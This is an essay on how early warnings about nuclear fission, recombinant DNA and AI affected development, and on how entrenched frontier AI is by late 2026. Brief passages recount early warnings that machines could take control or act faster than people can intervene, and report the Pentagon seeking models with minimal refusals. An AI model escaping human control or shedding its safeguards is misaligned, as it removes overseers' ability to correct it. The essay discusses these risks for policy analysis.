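News of nuclear fission reached Szilard in New York in January 1939. A chain reaction would be possible if each uranium nucleus released enough neutrons when it split. When Szilard suggested secrecy to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, Fermi replied, "Nuts!" On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris that physicists might have to stop publishing on the subject and that a cable might follow. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days later without mentioning secrecy. No cable came for weeks, and in March the French team published its finding that fission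 releases neutrons.

The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. After German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia that month, Szilard and Edward Teller persuaded Fermi to ask the *Physical Review* to hold back their papers. Szilard's group then won over two prominent British physicists, a laboratory in Washington and Niels Bohr, who had some doubts. Under their plan, scientists would still send papers to journals to prove who had made a discovery first, but the journals would not print them until it was safe.

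Joliot's team refused. They could hardly believe that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, came from two refugees. If others published first, the French might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power, which they thought was much closer than a bomb. An inaccurate American press release had also made them think the important facts were already leaking.

On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5), which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn the government and began experimenting with uranium. In Germany, three scientists wrote to their government. Weart concludes that the French paper set off official research programmes in both countries.

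Joliot had begun his fission experiments in late January, before Szilard's letter, so the warning does not seem to have given the French the idea. The published result, the kind Szilard had been trying to suppress, accelerated the work.

The same physicists accepted secrecy a year later. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and a student found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. This made it suitable as a moderator, the material in a reactor that slows neutrons so that the chain reaction can continue. A senior colleague got Fermi to keep the measurement secret. German scientists wrongly concluded from their own experiments that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, so they turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never obtained enough. In June 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit began asking journals to send him papers on fission before printing them. Within a few weeks his committee controlled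 what American scientists published on the subject, with no help from the government.

The secrecy was sustained, and it may have slowed the German programme. But American scientists continued their research and shared it privately, so the secrecy restricted who could build a bomb without making the United States any less likely to build one.

### The letter to Roosevelt

*Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account of the bomb project, credits the early efforts to restrict publication and to get government support largely to the same small group of foreign-born physicists around Szilard. After they failed to keep fission secret, they wanted the United States to stay ahead of Germany.

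In August 1939, Einstein and Szilard wrote *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt* (Einstein, 1939), which warned that a single bomb of a new type might destroy a whole port. They suggested that Roosevelt appoint someone to keep in touch with the physicists, secure a supply of uranium ore, and speed up the experiments with private money and equipment from industry. They added that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. They proposed no limit, so it would be unfair to count the letter as an early warning that failed to produce one.

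The letter reached Roosevelt in mid-October, and he set up a committee that did very little. Wellerstein (2014) points out in *A bomb without Einstein?* that Roosevelt had already heard about fission from someone else. By early 1941 the committee thought that atomic bombs were possible but unlikely to be ready soon. Then a British committee concluded that a bomb would be much easier to build than the Americans believed, and sent the physicist Mark Oliphant to make sure the Americans understood this. Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, took over the work in late 1941, and a full bomb project was under way by the end of 1942. Wellerstein thinks the United States might well have had the bomb at about the same time without the letter.

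His argument about the letter is convincing, but the British programme had also begun with a scientist, Thomson, warning his government. Physicists' warnings may therefore have hastened the bomb, even though the letter, the most famous of them, made little difference.

Physicists would have worked out the science anyway. Wellerstein quotes Ernest Lawrence, who directed a laboratory in Berkeley, as saying that if the Germans had not published the discovery of fission, the Americans would have made it within weeks. It is less clear that any government would have paid for a crash programme without the fear of a German bomb. That fear was reasonable in 1939, but Germany decided against a comparable effort in 1942, according to *Are you really in a race?*, and the Americans did not find out in time. Einstein later said that if he had known the Germans would fail, "I would have never lifted a finger"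 (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Albert Einstein, Leó Szilárd and the letter that led to Manhattan Project*). Without the warning, the bomb would probably have been built some years later, in peacetime.

### The Franck Report

By June 1945 the bomb was nearly ready and the military wanted it. In *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, including Szilard, secretly warned the government that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and destroy the trust needed to control nuclear weapons. They wanted the United States to demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of the other Allied nations. For international control, they suggested either rationing uranium ore or tracking every pound of it, with real inspections.

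The scientists expected other countries to need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, about four years later. The scientists also anticipated an entrenchment argument that Congress and the public would want something in return for the money already spent.

James Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. An aide told him, untruthfully, that the Secretary of War was out of town, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). The committee advising on the bomb had already recommended using it without warning, and on 16 June its scientific panel reported that it saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". Szilard then organised a petition, but President Truman did not see it before the attack on Hiroshima in August.

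Franck and colleagues knew more about the bomb than almost anyone, and most of their predictions were sound. Their failure fits Collingridge's view that control is hardest once people understand the danger. They also recognised that announcing a weapon could speed up its spread. They wrote that if international control was unlikely, the government should avoid even a demonstration, so that other countries would have to decide whether to join the race without knowing that the bomb worked.

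The experience of the scientists who built the atomic bomb also casts doubt on the idea that people who build a dangerous technology will be able to control it. Langosco (2022), in *Linkpost*, reviews a study of why those scientists had so little influence. The study suggests that only the people who make decisions can reliably affect them. Langosco accepts a weaker conclusion, that scientists need to understand the institutions they work in. Someone who believed the stronger conclusion might decide to found and run the next such project, which is roughly what several people worried about AI did.

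### AI warnings before 2023

In a 1951 lecture, Alan Turing said that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. Norbert Wiener warned in *Science* in 1960 that a machine might pursue a purpose its makers did not really want, faster than they could intervene. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines. He called the first such machine the last invention people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to keep under control. Good's warning was clearly also an advertisement for the technology. But *History of AI Safety* describes these early warnings as largely ignored, and people could build little with the computers of the time.

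The next people to give warnings had wealthy listeners. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded an institute in 2000 to build advanced AI, then became convinced that such AI might be catastrophic and turned to making it safe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took similar arguments to a much wider public with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Both mainly wanted more safety research and more care from developers, and neither was campaigning for a particular law.

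DeepMind began in London in 2010. One of its founders, Shane Legg, had belonged to the small group who wrote about the risks. In February 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, posted that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can). He said Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding when few people took the idea seriously, and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic. But Marginal Revolution's *EA, AI, and the rationality community* (2023) quotes a writer on LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky founded, who wrote that ideas about AI risk had played a substantial role in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and regretted it.

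OpenAI's origins are the best documented, because Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company made its founders' emails public. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI, in his view, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI".

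The later messages in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* show the founders considering safety and competition together. In June 2015 Altman wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement". He also suggested waiting until the laboratory was under way before releasing a letter about regulation, so in this instance the plan to build delayed a public call for rules. In November, according to an email that OpenAI itself published, he planned to require the board's consent before releasing any technology that might endanger humanity.

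Within three months of the announcement, fear of a rival had become a reason to hurry. By December Altman had heard that DeepMind was about to make his new recruits large counteroffers, and he proposed raising their pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. The following February, Musk wrote that OpenAI would either hire the best people in the world or "get whipped by Deepmind".

The founders had other motives too. In September 2017, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman emailed Musk and Altman to say that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship" and that they worried Musk might end up with one. They also admitted in the email, published in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, that the prospect of making money within two or three years had driven their recent decisions.

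Musk testified in April 2026 that OpenAI exists because Larry Page of Google called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). OpenAI's lawyers replied that he had lost a power struggle and resented it. The emails from 2015 are better evidence than either side's account in court, because the founders wrote them before their legal dispute.

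Astral Codex Ten's *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* recounts how several people left OpenAI in 2021 to found Anthropic, which they presented as a more safety-conscious alternative. OpenAI worried them, just as Google's control of DeepMind had worried OpenAI's founders. Each attempt to build AI more safely added a competitor, which could give the next group a reason to start a lab.

An invented example shows when adding a safer builder reduces the risk of disaster. Suppose that a careless laboratory has a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster if it is the first to build very powerful AI, and a careful one has a 10 per cent chance. If a careful newcomer has an even chance of finishing first, the risk falls from 20 to 15 per cent. But competition leaves less time for testing. If this adds more than 5 percentage points to the risk at both laboratories, a disaster is more likely than it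 was without the newcomer. If the newcomer has only a one in five chance of finishing first, an increase of 2 points cancels the benefit. The founders of a laboratory are badly placed to make this estimate because they are likely to overrate both their own carefulness and their chance of finishing first.

### Would the laboratories have come anyway?

In July 2026 Musk told *The Economist* that founding OpenAI, and Anthropic's later departure from it, had effects that "accelerated AI, which wasn't really my intention" (*Elon Musk on AI* (2026)). He is not a neutral witness, because he runs a competing company and wants credit for good intentions, but his admission is also partly self-critical.

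There is good evidence that other companies would have developed powerful AI without any of these warnings. When OpenAI began, Google and Facebook were already competing for researchers. According to the emails, one researcher at Facebook earned $800,000 a year. Musk wanted to announce $1 billion in funding because $100 million would sound "hopeless" next to what those companies were spending. In 2017, Google's researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

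The laboratories may still have affected the timing. OpenAI bet on much larger language models earlier than most of its competitors, and ChatGPT showed investors in 2022 what such models could do. Some people who worry about AI risk accept that this accelerated progress but doubt that a delay would have helped. They think chips would have kept improving, so developers who started later could have moved faster, and perhaps none of the leading developers would have cared about the risks.

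Without Yudkowsky, other companies would most likely have built similar AI a few years later. The case that his warnings sped up AI is strongest for DeepMind, since in 2010 very few investors would pay for research on general AI, and people who worried about its dangers also took the technology seriously. Ord (2022), writing about the atomic bomb, warns that such a technology might not develop the same way twice. That applies to AI too, and nobody can test how it would have developed since 2010 without Yudkowsky.

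### The same warnings built a safety field

People who heard the early warnings about AI also created organisations to study how to make it safe. Yudkowsky's institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a study in 2015 of whether Szilard had reduced the danger from nuclear weapons by predicting them early (MIRI's *New report* (2015)). *Timeline of AI safety* records large grants from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and the growth in 2021 of two research groups, the Alignment Research Center and Redwood Research. Without the early warnings, many of these researchers would probably have started only after ChatGPT, with far less earlier work to build on.

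Something similar happened on a smaller scale with the atomic bomb, when members of Franck's committee helped to found the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945. The *Bulletin* warned the public about nuclear weapons for decades.

Safety research may make limits on AI easier to design, but it is not itself a limit, and it can also speed up the technology. Before founding the Alignment Research Center, Paul Christiano helped develop a way of training AI on human judgements of its answers. He was working on safety, but the method also helped make chatbots useful enough to sell. The early warnings therefore probably both sped up AI and improved people's ability to manage it, and it is hard to say which effect is larger.

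### Early dates and different audiences

Recombinant DNA is an important exception to the idea that early warnings encourage builders. Paul Berg's panel warned the scientists who could do the experiments early, and they stopped. An early warning to builders is therefore not enough to speed up a technology. The biologists had little reason to think that a worse group would do the experiments first, whereas the physicists feared Germany and OpenAI's founders feared Google.

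| Warning | Audience | What the warners wanted | Feared rival | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szilard, 1935 | British physicists | Private sharing of dangerous results | None yet at work | Almost nothing |
| Szilard's group, spring 1939 | Physicists outside the dictatorships | A delay in publication | Germany; for the French, other laboratories | Wide agreement, then collapse |
| Einstein and Szilard, August 1939 | President Roosevelt | Uranium and faster research | Germany | A weak committee |
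| Breit and others, 1940 | American physicists and editors | Secrecy about fission | Germany | Effective secrecy within weeks |
| Franck and colleagues, 1945 | Secretary of War | A demonstration and international control | Future nuclear powers | Use of the bomb without warning |
| Berg's panel, 1974 | Biologists | A pause in some experiments | None | A pause, then safety rules |
| Yudkowsky and Bostrom, 2000 to 2014 | Researchers, investors and the public | Safety research and care | For OpenAI's founders, Google | A safety field and new laboratories |

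To separate the effect of a warning's date from that of its audience, a historian would need to compare warnings given to different people at the same time, and warnings given to the same people at different times. Szilard's two efforts in 1939 come close to the first comparison. Within five months, he asked physicists to hold back results, which most agreed to do, and then he and Einstein asked President Roosevelt to speed up research. But the request changed along with the audience, so either could explain the different results. American physicists provide the second comparison, since they gave up on secrecy in April 1939 but accepted it in the summer of 1940. Germany had defeated France by then, so the later date alone may not explain why they accepted.

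A larger study could record whom each early warner addressed, what they asked for, and whether the audience feared a rival. It could then compare how quickly spending rose on those technologies and on similar ones that nobody had warned about. If warning early speeds up a technology regardless of audience, spending should rise even after warnings addressed only to regulators. If the effect depends on the audience, spending should rise mainly after warnings to people who could build the technology and thought someone else was about to.

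The date of a warning probably has some effect of its own, because an early warning tells people more that they don't already know. But people also have to believe the warning for it to speed up the technology. Szilard had a lot to tell people in 1935, but almost nobody believed him. By October 1939 Roosevelt had already heard about fission, so a warning had less to tell him. A warning is most likely to speed up a technology in the short period when a few people with money believe in it and most of their competitors do not, as with general AI in 2010.

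## How entrenched frontier AI is at the end of 2026

In 2010, when DeepMind was looking for its first investors, a warning about general AI was clearly early. By December 2026, frontier AI is an industry with more than a billion users, and its customers include the American armed forces, so a new warning about today's products is late. But people can use a technology every day and still manage without it, so how entrenched frontier AI is depends on what each group would lose if AI were limited and what that group could use instead.

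### Revenue, losses and economic growth

OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times its level a year earlier, according to Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, so it spent about two dollars for every dollar it earned. Anthropic took in $16.96 billion and had an operating loss of $567 million. The revenue gap is partly due to accounting, because Anthropic's figure includes what its cloud partners sell for it, while OpenAI's excludes its partners' share of some sales.

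Annualised revenue, which projects current sales over a whole year, is a less reliable figure. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI put its own at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before. Both companies are large by any measure, but their exact sizes are too uncertain to base an argument on.

AI also affects people who never use it, through the wider economy. American growth rose from an annual rate of 2.2 per cent in the second quarter to 4.3 per cent in the third (Brown, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, 2026). The government raised its third-quarter figure from a first estimate of 3.4 per cent because consumers had spent more than it thought and businesses had invested more in software and AI infrastructure. In the first estimate, investment in computers and related equipment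 grew at a rate of 37.4 per cent, while housing investment fell by 3.3 per cent as data centres displaced home building (Rainey, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, 2026).

AI's share of this growth is easy to overstate because many of the chips and servers are imported. Imports are subtracted when GDP is calculated, so if an American company buys $1 billion of servers made in Asia, investment and imports both rise by $1 billion and GDP does not change. According to a Chinese report on the revised figures, *美国三季度GDP增速大幅上修至4.3% AI投资成经济增长核心引擎* (牛, 2026), business investment grew at a rate of 16.1 per cent, but net exports took 3.21 percentage points off growth. Some of the imports had nothing to do with AI, so its net share of growth cannot be calculated from these figures.

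Total spending matters more for entrenchment than the net contribution to GDP. A data centre full of imported chips may add little to GDP in the quarter when a company buys them, but its owners and lenders will still lose money if a limit leaves it idle. Politicians also like to take credit for growth. When the first estimate came out, President Trump told reporters that the country was doing "unbelievably well", so he will not want to be blamed for ending the boom.

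### Customers who change supplier but keep using AI

At least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues' safety report. The best public evidence about business customers comes from the prospectus Anthropic filed in October before selling shares to the public. Fried (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* that half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, pay Anthropic $100,000 a year, and that 250 customers pay $10 million or more. Sacra, which collects data for investors, counts about 40 million smaller customers as well, and puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900 per cent, meaning that customers who were already paying a year ago now spend about nine times as much.

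Yet Anthropic accounted for less than 0.1 per cent of the Fortune 500 customers' total expenses in the third quarter. Investors took this as a sign that sales could grow a great deal. It is poor evidence that these companies could do without AI, because an organisation can depend on something it spends little on, as a hospital does on its appointment software.

A better test of entrenchment is how long it would take to go back to the old way of working. Most people who lost a chat assistant could return to a search engine the same day. A firm that has handed much of its programming to coding agents would have to hire programmers or have its current ones write the code they now only check. The longer it has relied on agents, the fewer of its staff will know the code well. Coding agents are therefore probably more entrenched than chat assistants, even though far fewer people use them.

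Customers change suppliers easily. In April 2026 Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time, according to figures from the payments company Ramp in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Michael Levine, the chief financial officer of Fireblocks, told Axios, "You can't make a three- or five-year bet in this space." Many of Anthropic's customers pay by usage and have no further commitment. Its quarterly growth then slowed from 144 per cent to about 47 per cent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames this partly on customers liking Anthropic's models less than rival models.

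In Arthur's model of lock-in, this would be a market in which neither A nor B has won. But a limit on frontier AI would apply to both, and customers' switching between them isn't evidence that they could give up both. The ability to switch makes it easier to restrict one company, but not to impose a general limit. It may make a general limit slightly harder, since a customer with three suppliers has less reason to keep the old way of working as a backup.

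### The Pentagon replaces a supplier

The US Department of Defense began working with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025 (Albon, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, 2025). That December it opened GenAI.mil, a platform that gave its staff access to Google's Gemini. The platform's daily users multiplied in six months (Constantin, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, 2026). In September 2026 the department added ChatGPT and Grok and offered the platform to 3 million military and civilian staff (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, 2026).

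More than 2 million people used GenAI.mil in one week, according to Graham's *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (2026). Far fewer seem to rely on it. The number of power users reported in Harper's *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (2026) would be about a sixth of the staff with access. A clerk who asks a chatbot to shorten an email counts as a user but would have little trouble working without it.

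Classified work is better evidence of dependence, because the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic tested that dependence. Anthropic had refused to let the armed forces use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon blacklisted the company and began to replace its models. By mid-June it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other suppliers and announced that it would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider" (Fortune, 2026). On 27 August a judge ordered the Pentagon to withdraw the blacklisting, calling it illegal retaliation for the company's criticism of the Trump administration (The Information). Two weeks later the Pentagon was still poised to move all its classified AI work away from Anthropic by October (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

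The department therefore replaced an important supplier within months, which is fast for an organisation that often takes many years to replace a weapon. But it replaced Anthropic's models with other frontier models, and apparently never considered doing the work without such models. To stop using frontier AI, it would now have to give up products from several suppliers.

The dispute also shows a customer trying to remove limits that a developer had set. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes contracts with all four companies, which The Intercept obtained by suing. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that, according to one of the documents, the military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". Developers train models to refuse some dangerous requests, so a model that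 rarely refuses has fewer safeguards. Some refusals are mistakes, which would be a nuisance to an officer planning a lawful attack. Still, a developer that wants to keep a voluntary limit now risks losing a large customer to a rival that will drop it.

Senior officials have also begun to defend the technology as a whole. According to Graham, the Pentagon's top AI officer answered calls to slow AI development by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". Hughes would have called this momentum, because officials began to speak of chatbots as armaments only after the armed forces started to use them.

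### Money in politics

AI companies and investors have started to spend heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a campaign fund that supports candidates who favour light regulation, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that wants stronger safeguards. Both figures predate most of the 2026 campaign.

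These sums are small for the industry. OpenAI earned more than $100 million a day in the third quarter, so the companies could afford to spend many times as much if a serious limit looked likely. Henderson faced a similar imbalance in 1925, when he argued against General Motors with no campaign fund. But the AI industry is more divided than the makers of leaded petrol were, and someone who proposes a limit on AI can hope for support from at least one large company.

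Even a company that sincerely wants rules for the industry can oppose one that would reduce its sales. In June 2026 Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington for a weekend to argue against an export control on its products.

Voters may be stronger opponents than any campaign group, because data centres are large buildings near people's homes. In November Futurism described an "overwhelming rebuke" to data centres from voters, and OpenAI responded by promising to build more. People who object to a nearby data centre do not necessarily want limits on AI, but they can delay construction without proving that AI is dangerous.

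### Data centres and the four signs of scale

Collingridge's four signs of an inflexible technology are long lead times, large units, capital intensity and specialised infrastructure. Data centres clearly show two of them.

*Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (September 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, puts Colossus 2 first. The site belongs to Musk's SpaceX and has an estimated 946 megawatts of power for its computers, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces.

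Frontier AI is also capital-intensive. Fried reports that Anthropic has promised to spend $637 billion on computing, more than nine years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Other readers of the same filing got different totals, probably because they counted different obligations. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, while Mowshowitz put all the commitments at roughly $800 billion. Many of the contracts require Anthropic to make minimum payments however little of the capacity it uses.

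Frontier AI has shorter lead times than a nuclear power station, but companies still commit years ahead. In April 2026 Anthropic agreed to take about 3.5 gigawatts of Google's chips, which Broadcom will supply from 2027 to 2031, according to the investment site inter.capital. If someone discovers a serious danger in 2028, Anthropic will still have three years of chips on order.

Some of the largest contracts can be cancelled early. Anthropic may pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion through 2029, in payments due to reach $3.1 billion a month, but either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. Cancelling would cost Anthropic about $9.3 billion, less than a tenth of the full amount. SpaceX would then own an expensive site without a tenant, so most of the cost of limiting AI would shift to SpaceX, which could also lobby against the limit.

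AI chips are of little use for most work outside AI, but the same chips can run a safer model or one that designs medicines. A limit on one dangerous use of AI would therefore leave the data centres nearly as busy as before. A cap on the total computing power developers may use in training would be much more expensive, because some data centres would no longer be needed. Lawmakers who worry about cost have a good reason to prefer limits on specific uses.

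The long contracts may also produce something like Collingridge's hedging circle. A company that must pay for computing whether or not anyone uses it will want to fill the capacity, and it can do so by lowering prices. OpenAI's "aggressive price cuts" helped restore its growth in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). If customers respond by finding more uses for AI, demand will rise as the companies forecast, and they will order more data centres.

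Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, cite a McKinsey estimate that data centres will need 171 to 219 gigawatts by 2030, compared with about 60 in 2023, and that AI could account for around 70 per cent of the total. They argue that AI creates path dependence as people build it into farming, energy and other systems, and that governments should assess large projects before approving them. Their evidence for path dependence is thin, since it comes from a literature review and six interviews that they describe as illustrations. Farmers' dependence on AI is harder to show than the construction of data centres.

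### Models that nobody can recall

Models with published weights are a separate problem, because their developers cannot recall them. Many American companies now use such models, and most of the concern in Washington is about the Chinese ones. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026) describes a report by the Republican chairs of two US House committees. The chairs found that companies including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor had adopted Chinese models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customise. They warned that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to encourage the use of American open models.

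The chairs are mainly worried about China, and "years" may be an exaggeration, given how quickly the Pentagon replaced Anthropic's models. But a customised model is harder to replace, because a company may have trained it further on its own data and built software around its quirks. If the estimate is roughly right, such models have become entrenched, in Collingridge's sense, within about two years.

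American open models would solve the problem that the committee chairs describe, but they would be no easier to recall. A government can order a company to stop using a model, at some cost to the company, but it cannot order every unknown person with a copy to delete it. Companies will drop an old model when a better one appears. For someone who wants help with a cyberattack, though, the old model remains just as useful until the people under attack improve their defences.

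Companies that keep their weights private do not have complete control either. Between 5 and 7 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who broke its policies or terms of service. Some outside experts think that much of this revenue came from distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. The copy is usually imperfect, but it remains even if the company withdraws the original.

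### Why a late limit might still work

Frontier AI depends on a few companies, and a government could enforce a limit through them. Anthropic has contracts for three families of chips, from Amazon, Google and Nvidia. One Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also run the online marketplaces that brought in nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. In 2025 about 81 per cent of what OpenAI spent on delivering its products went to Microsoft, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by Cape Fear Advisors.

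CFCs were similarly easier to limit because a handful of companies made most of them. But DuPont could expect to sell the replacements, whereas Amazon, Google and Microsoft would lose in several ways from a limit on AI, because they have invested in Anthropic, sell it computing power and take a share of its sales. They might still accept a limit that favoured safer models, which they could sell through the same marketplaces. A regulator can easily find and inspect a few large companies, but such companies are also good at defending themselves.

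Developers replace AI models within months, which also gives regulators an unusual advantage. When the United States began to remove lead from petrol, old cars that ran on leaded fuel stayed on the roads for many years. By contrast, Mowshowitz mentions three successive versions of Anthropic's Opus model in one short passage on the company's difficulties in 2026. A rule that applied only to new models would therefore cover most commercial use within a year or so, without taking away any model that customers already had. This is probably the best argument that AI is less entrenched than its size suggests, but it does not apply to downloaded models, which people can keep indefinitely.

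Developers also depend on investors. OpenAI cannot lose more than $10 billion a quarter without raising money. According to The Straits Times, it was seeking funds in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, having postponed its IPO until 2027. Even Google planned to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). If investors lost confidence, AI spending could fall faster than any government would be willing to cut it.

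A crash would be a poor substitute for a limit, because it would stop useful and dangerous projects alike and would not remove weights that had already been published. Investors have also shown little sign of leaving. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, and it already had more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments. Since the listing, anyone whose pension fund holds Anthropic shares also stands to lose a little money if a government restricts the company's products.

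### The stage of each use

On the five-stage scale, these uses of AI are at different points.

| Use | Stage | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chat assistants | 4 | Hundreds of millions of users, most of whom could return to older tools quickly |
| Coding agents | 4 | Fewer users, but firms are reorganising their work around them |
| Military office work | 4 | More than 2 million users in a week, with little evidence yet that the Pentagon would struggle without it |
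| Classified military work | Between 4 and 5 | The Pentagon changed supplier and kept the technology |
| Downloadable models | 4 | Many companies use them, and nobody can recall a copy |
| AI much more capable than today's | 1 or 2 | Developers have plans and perhaps laboratory versions, but no customers |

Autonomous weapons are a separate case. Their use is new and limited, which puts the simpler kinds at about stage 3. The boundary between stages 4 and 5 is the most doubtful, because the scale defines stage 5 by how hard it would be for a government to replace a technology. The Pentagon has shown that it can replace one supplier of frontier AI, but nobody outside the department knows what would happen if it had to replace all of them.

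### AI that nobody has built yet

Many of the most serious warnings concern AI well beyond today's products. A warning about such AI is still early if the AI counts as a new technology, but late if it is only the next version of an existing product.

There is a good case for calling frontier AI new, because nobody depends on an ability that no model has yet. A limit on more capable models would take nothing away from people who use AI today. They would keep their chat assistants and coding agents, and the Pentagon would keep GenAI.mil. Mirror bacteria are similar, since chemists can keep making useful mirror molecules without anyone creating the organism.

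Nobody expects to make money from mirror bacteria, whereas investors in frontier AI have already paid for models that do not exist yet. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's core plan is to have its AI help build more capable successors, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. It told the same investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). Mowshowitz also concludes that Anthropic will not slow down unless the whole industry does.

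Anthropic needs its revenue to grow to meet its computing commitments, as a rough calculation shows. If it has to pay the $637 billion in equal parts over five years and can cancel none of it, it owes about $127 billion a year. At the third-quarter rate, its revenue is about $68 billion a year, which leaves a gap of nearly $60 billion before staff costs. If a limit on new models stopped revenue from growing, the company's cash and the money from the share sale would cover that gap for about three and a half years before running out.

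But a limit on new models might not stop Anthropic's revenue from growing. Its largest customers spend less than a thousandth of their budgets on its products, and they could find many more uses for the models they already have. Anthropic could also survive a limit on every developer better than a limit on it alone, because its customers couldn't switch to a more capable model. The companies would fight very hard against a limit on more capable AI, but it would be less likely to ruin them than the size of their commitments suggests.

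A developer that finishes a better model can also offer it to everyone who used the last one, often on the same day and through the same software, whereas a new drug or aircraft has to gain customers gradually. The Pentagon opened two more companies' models to 3 million people by adding them to a platform it already had. A new model can therefore go from a laboratory demonstration to mass use with almost no time at stage 3, when Renic thought a limit on a weapon was most likely to succeed.

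Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that market dominance and infrastructure can make a technology's course difficult or impossible to reverse, so the timing of rules for AI matters as much as their content. Paz reasons from the general theory of complex systems and does not measure how far this has happened. The evidence from 2026 supports a narrower claim. It is still early to limit AI beyond today's models, in that no users depend on it yet, but late in that investors already have a great deal to lose. A limit would meet the opposition of a mature industry, but without the millions of dependent customers who usually make that opposition effective. Those customers would arrive within days of a release, so a limit on a new model is easiest to impose before its developer releases it.

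## What limits warnings about AI have produced

By December 2026 no American law stopped a company from training or releasing a frontier model because the model was dangerous. People had been warning about such models since ChatGPT gave AI a mass market in the winter of 2022–23. Any warning about chat assistants was soon late, but the best-known warnings concerned more capable AI that nobody was using yet. Some of those who gave them asked for limits on models that no developer had released, which ought to be the easiest kind of limit to impose.

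### A letter and two statements

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about large-scale risks, published an open letter asking every laboratory to stop training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.

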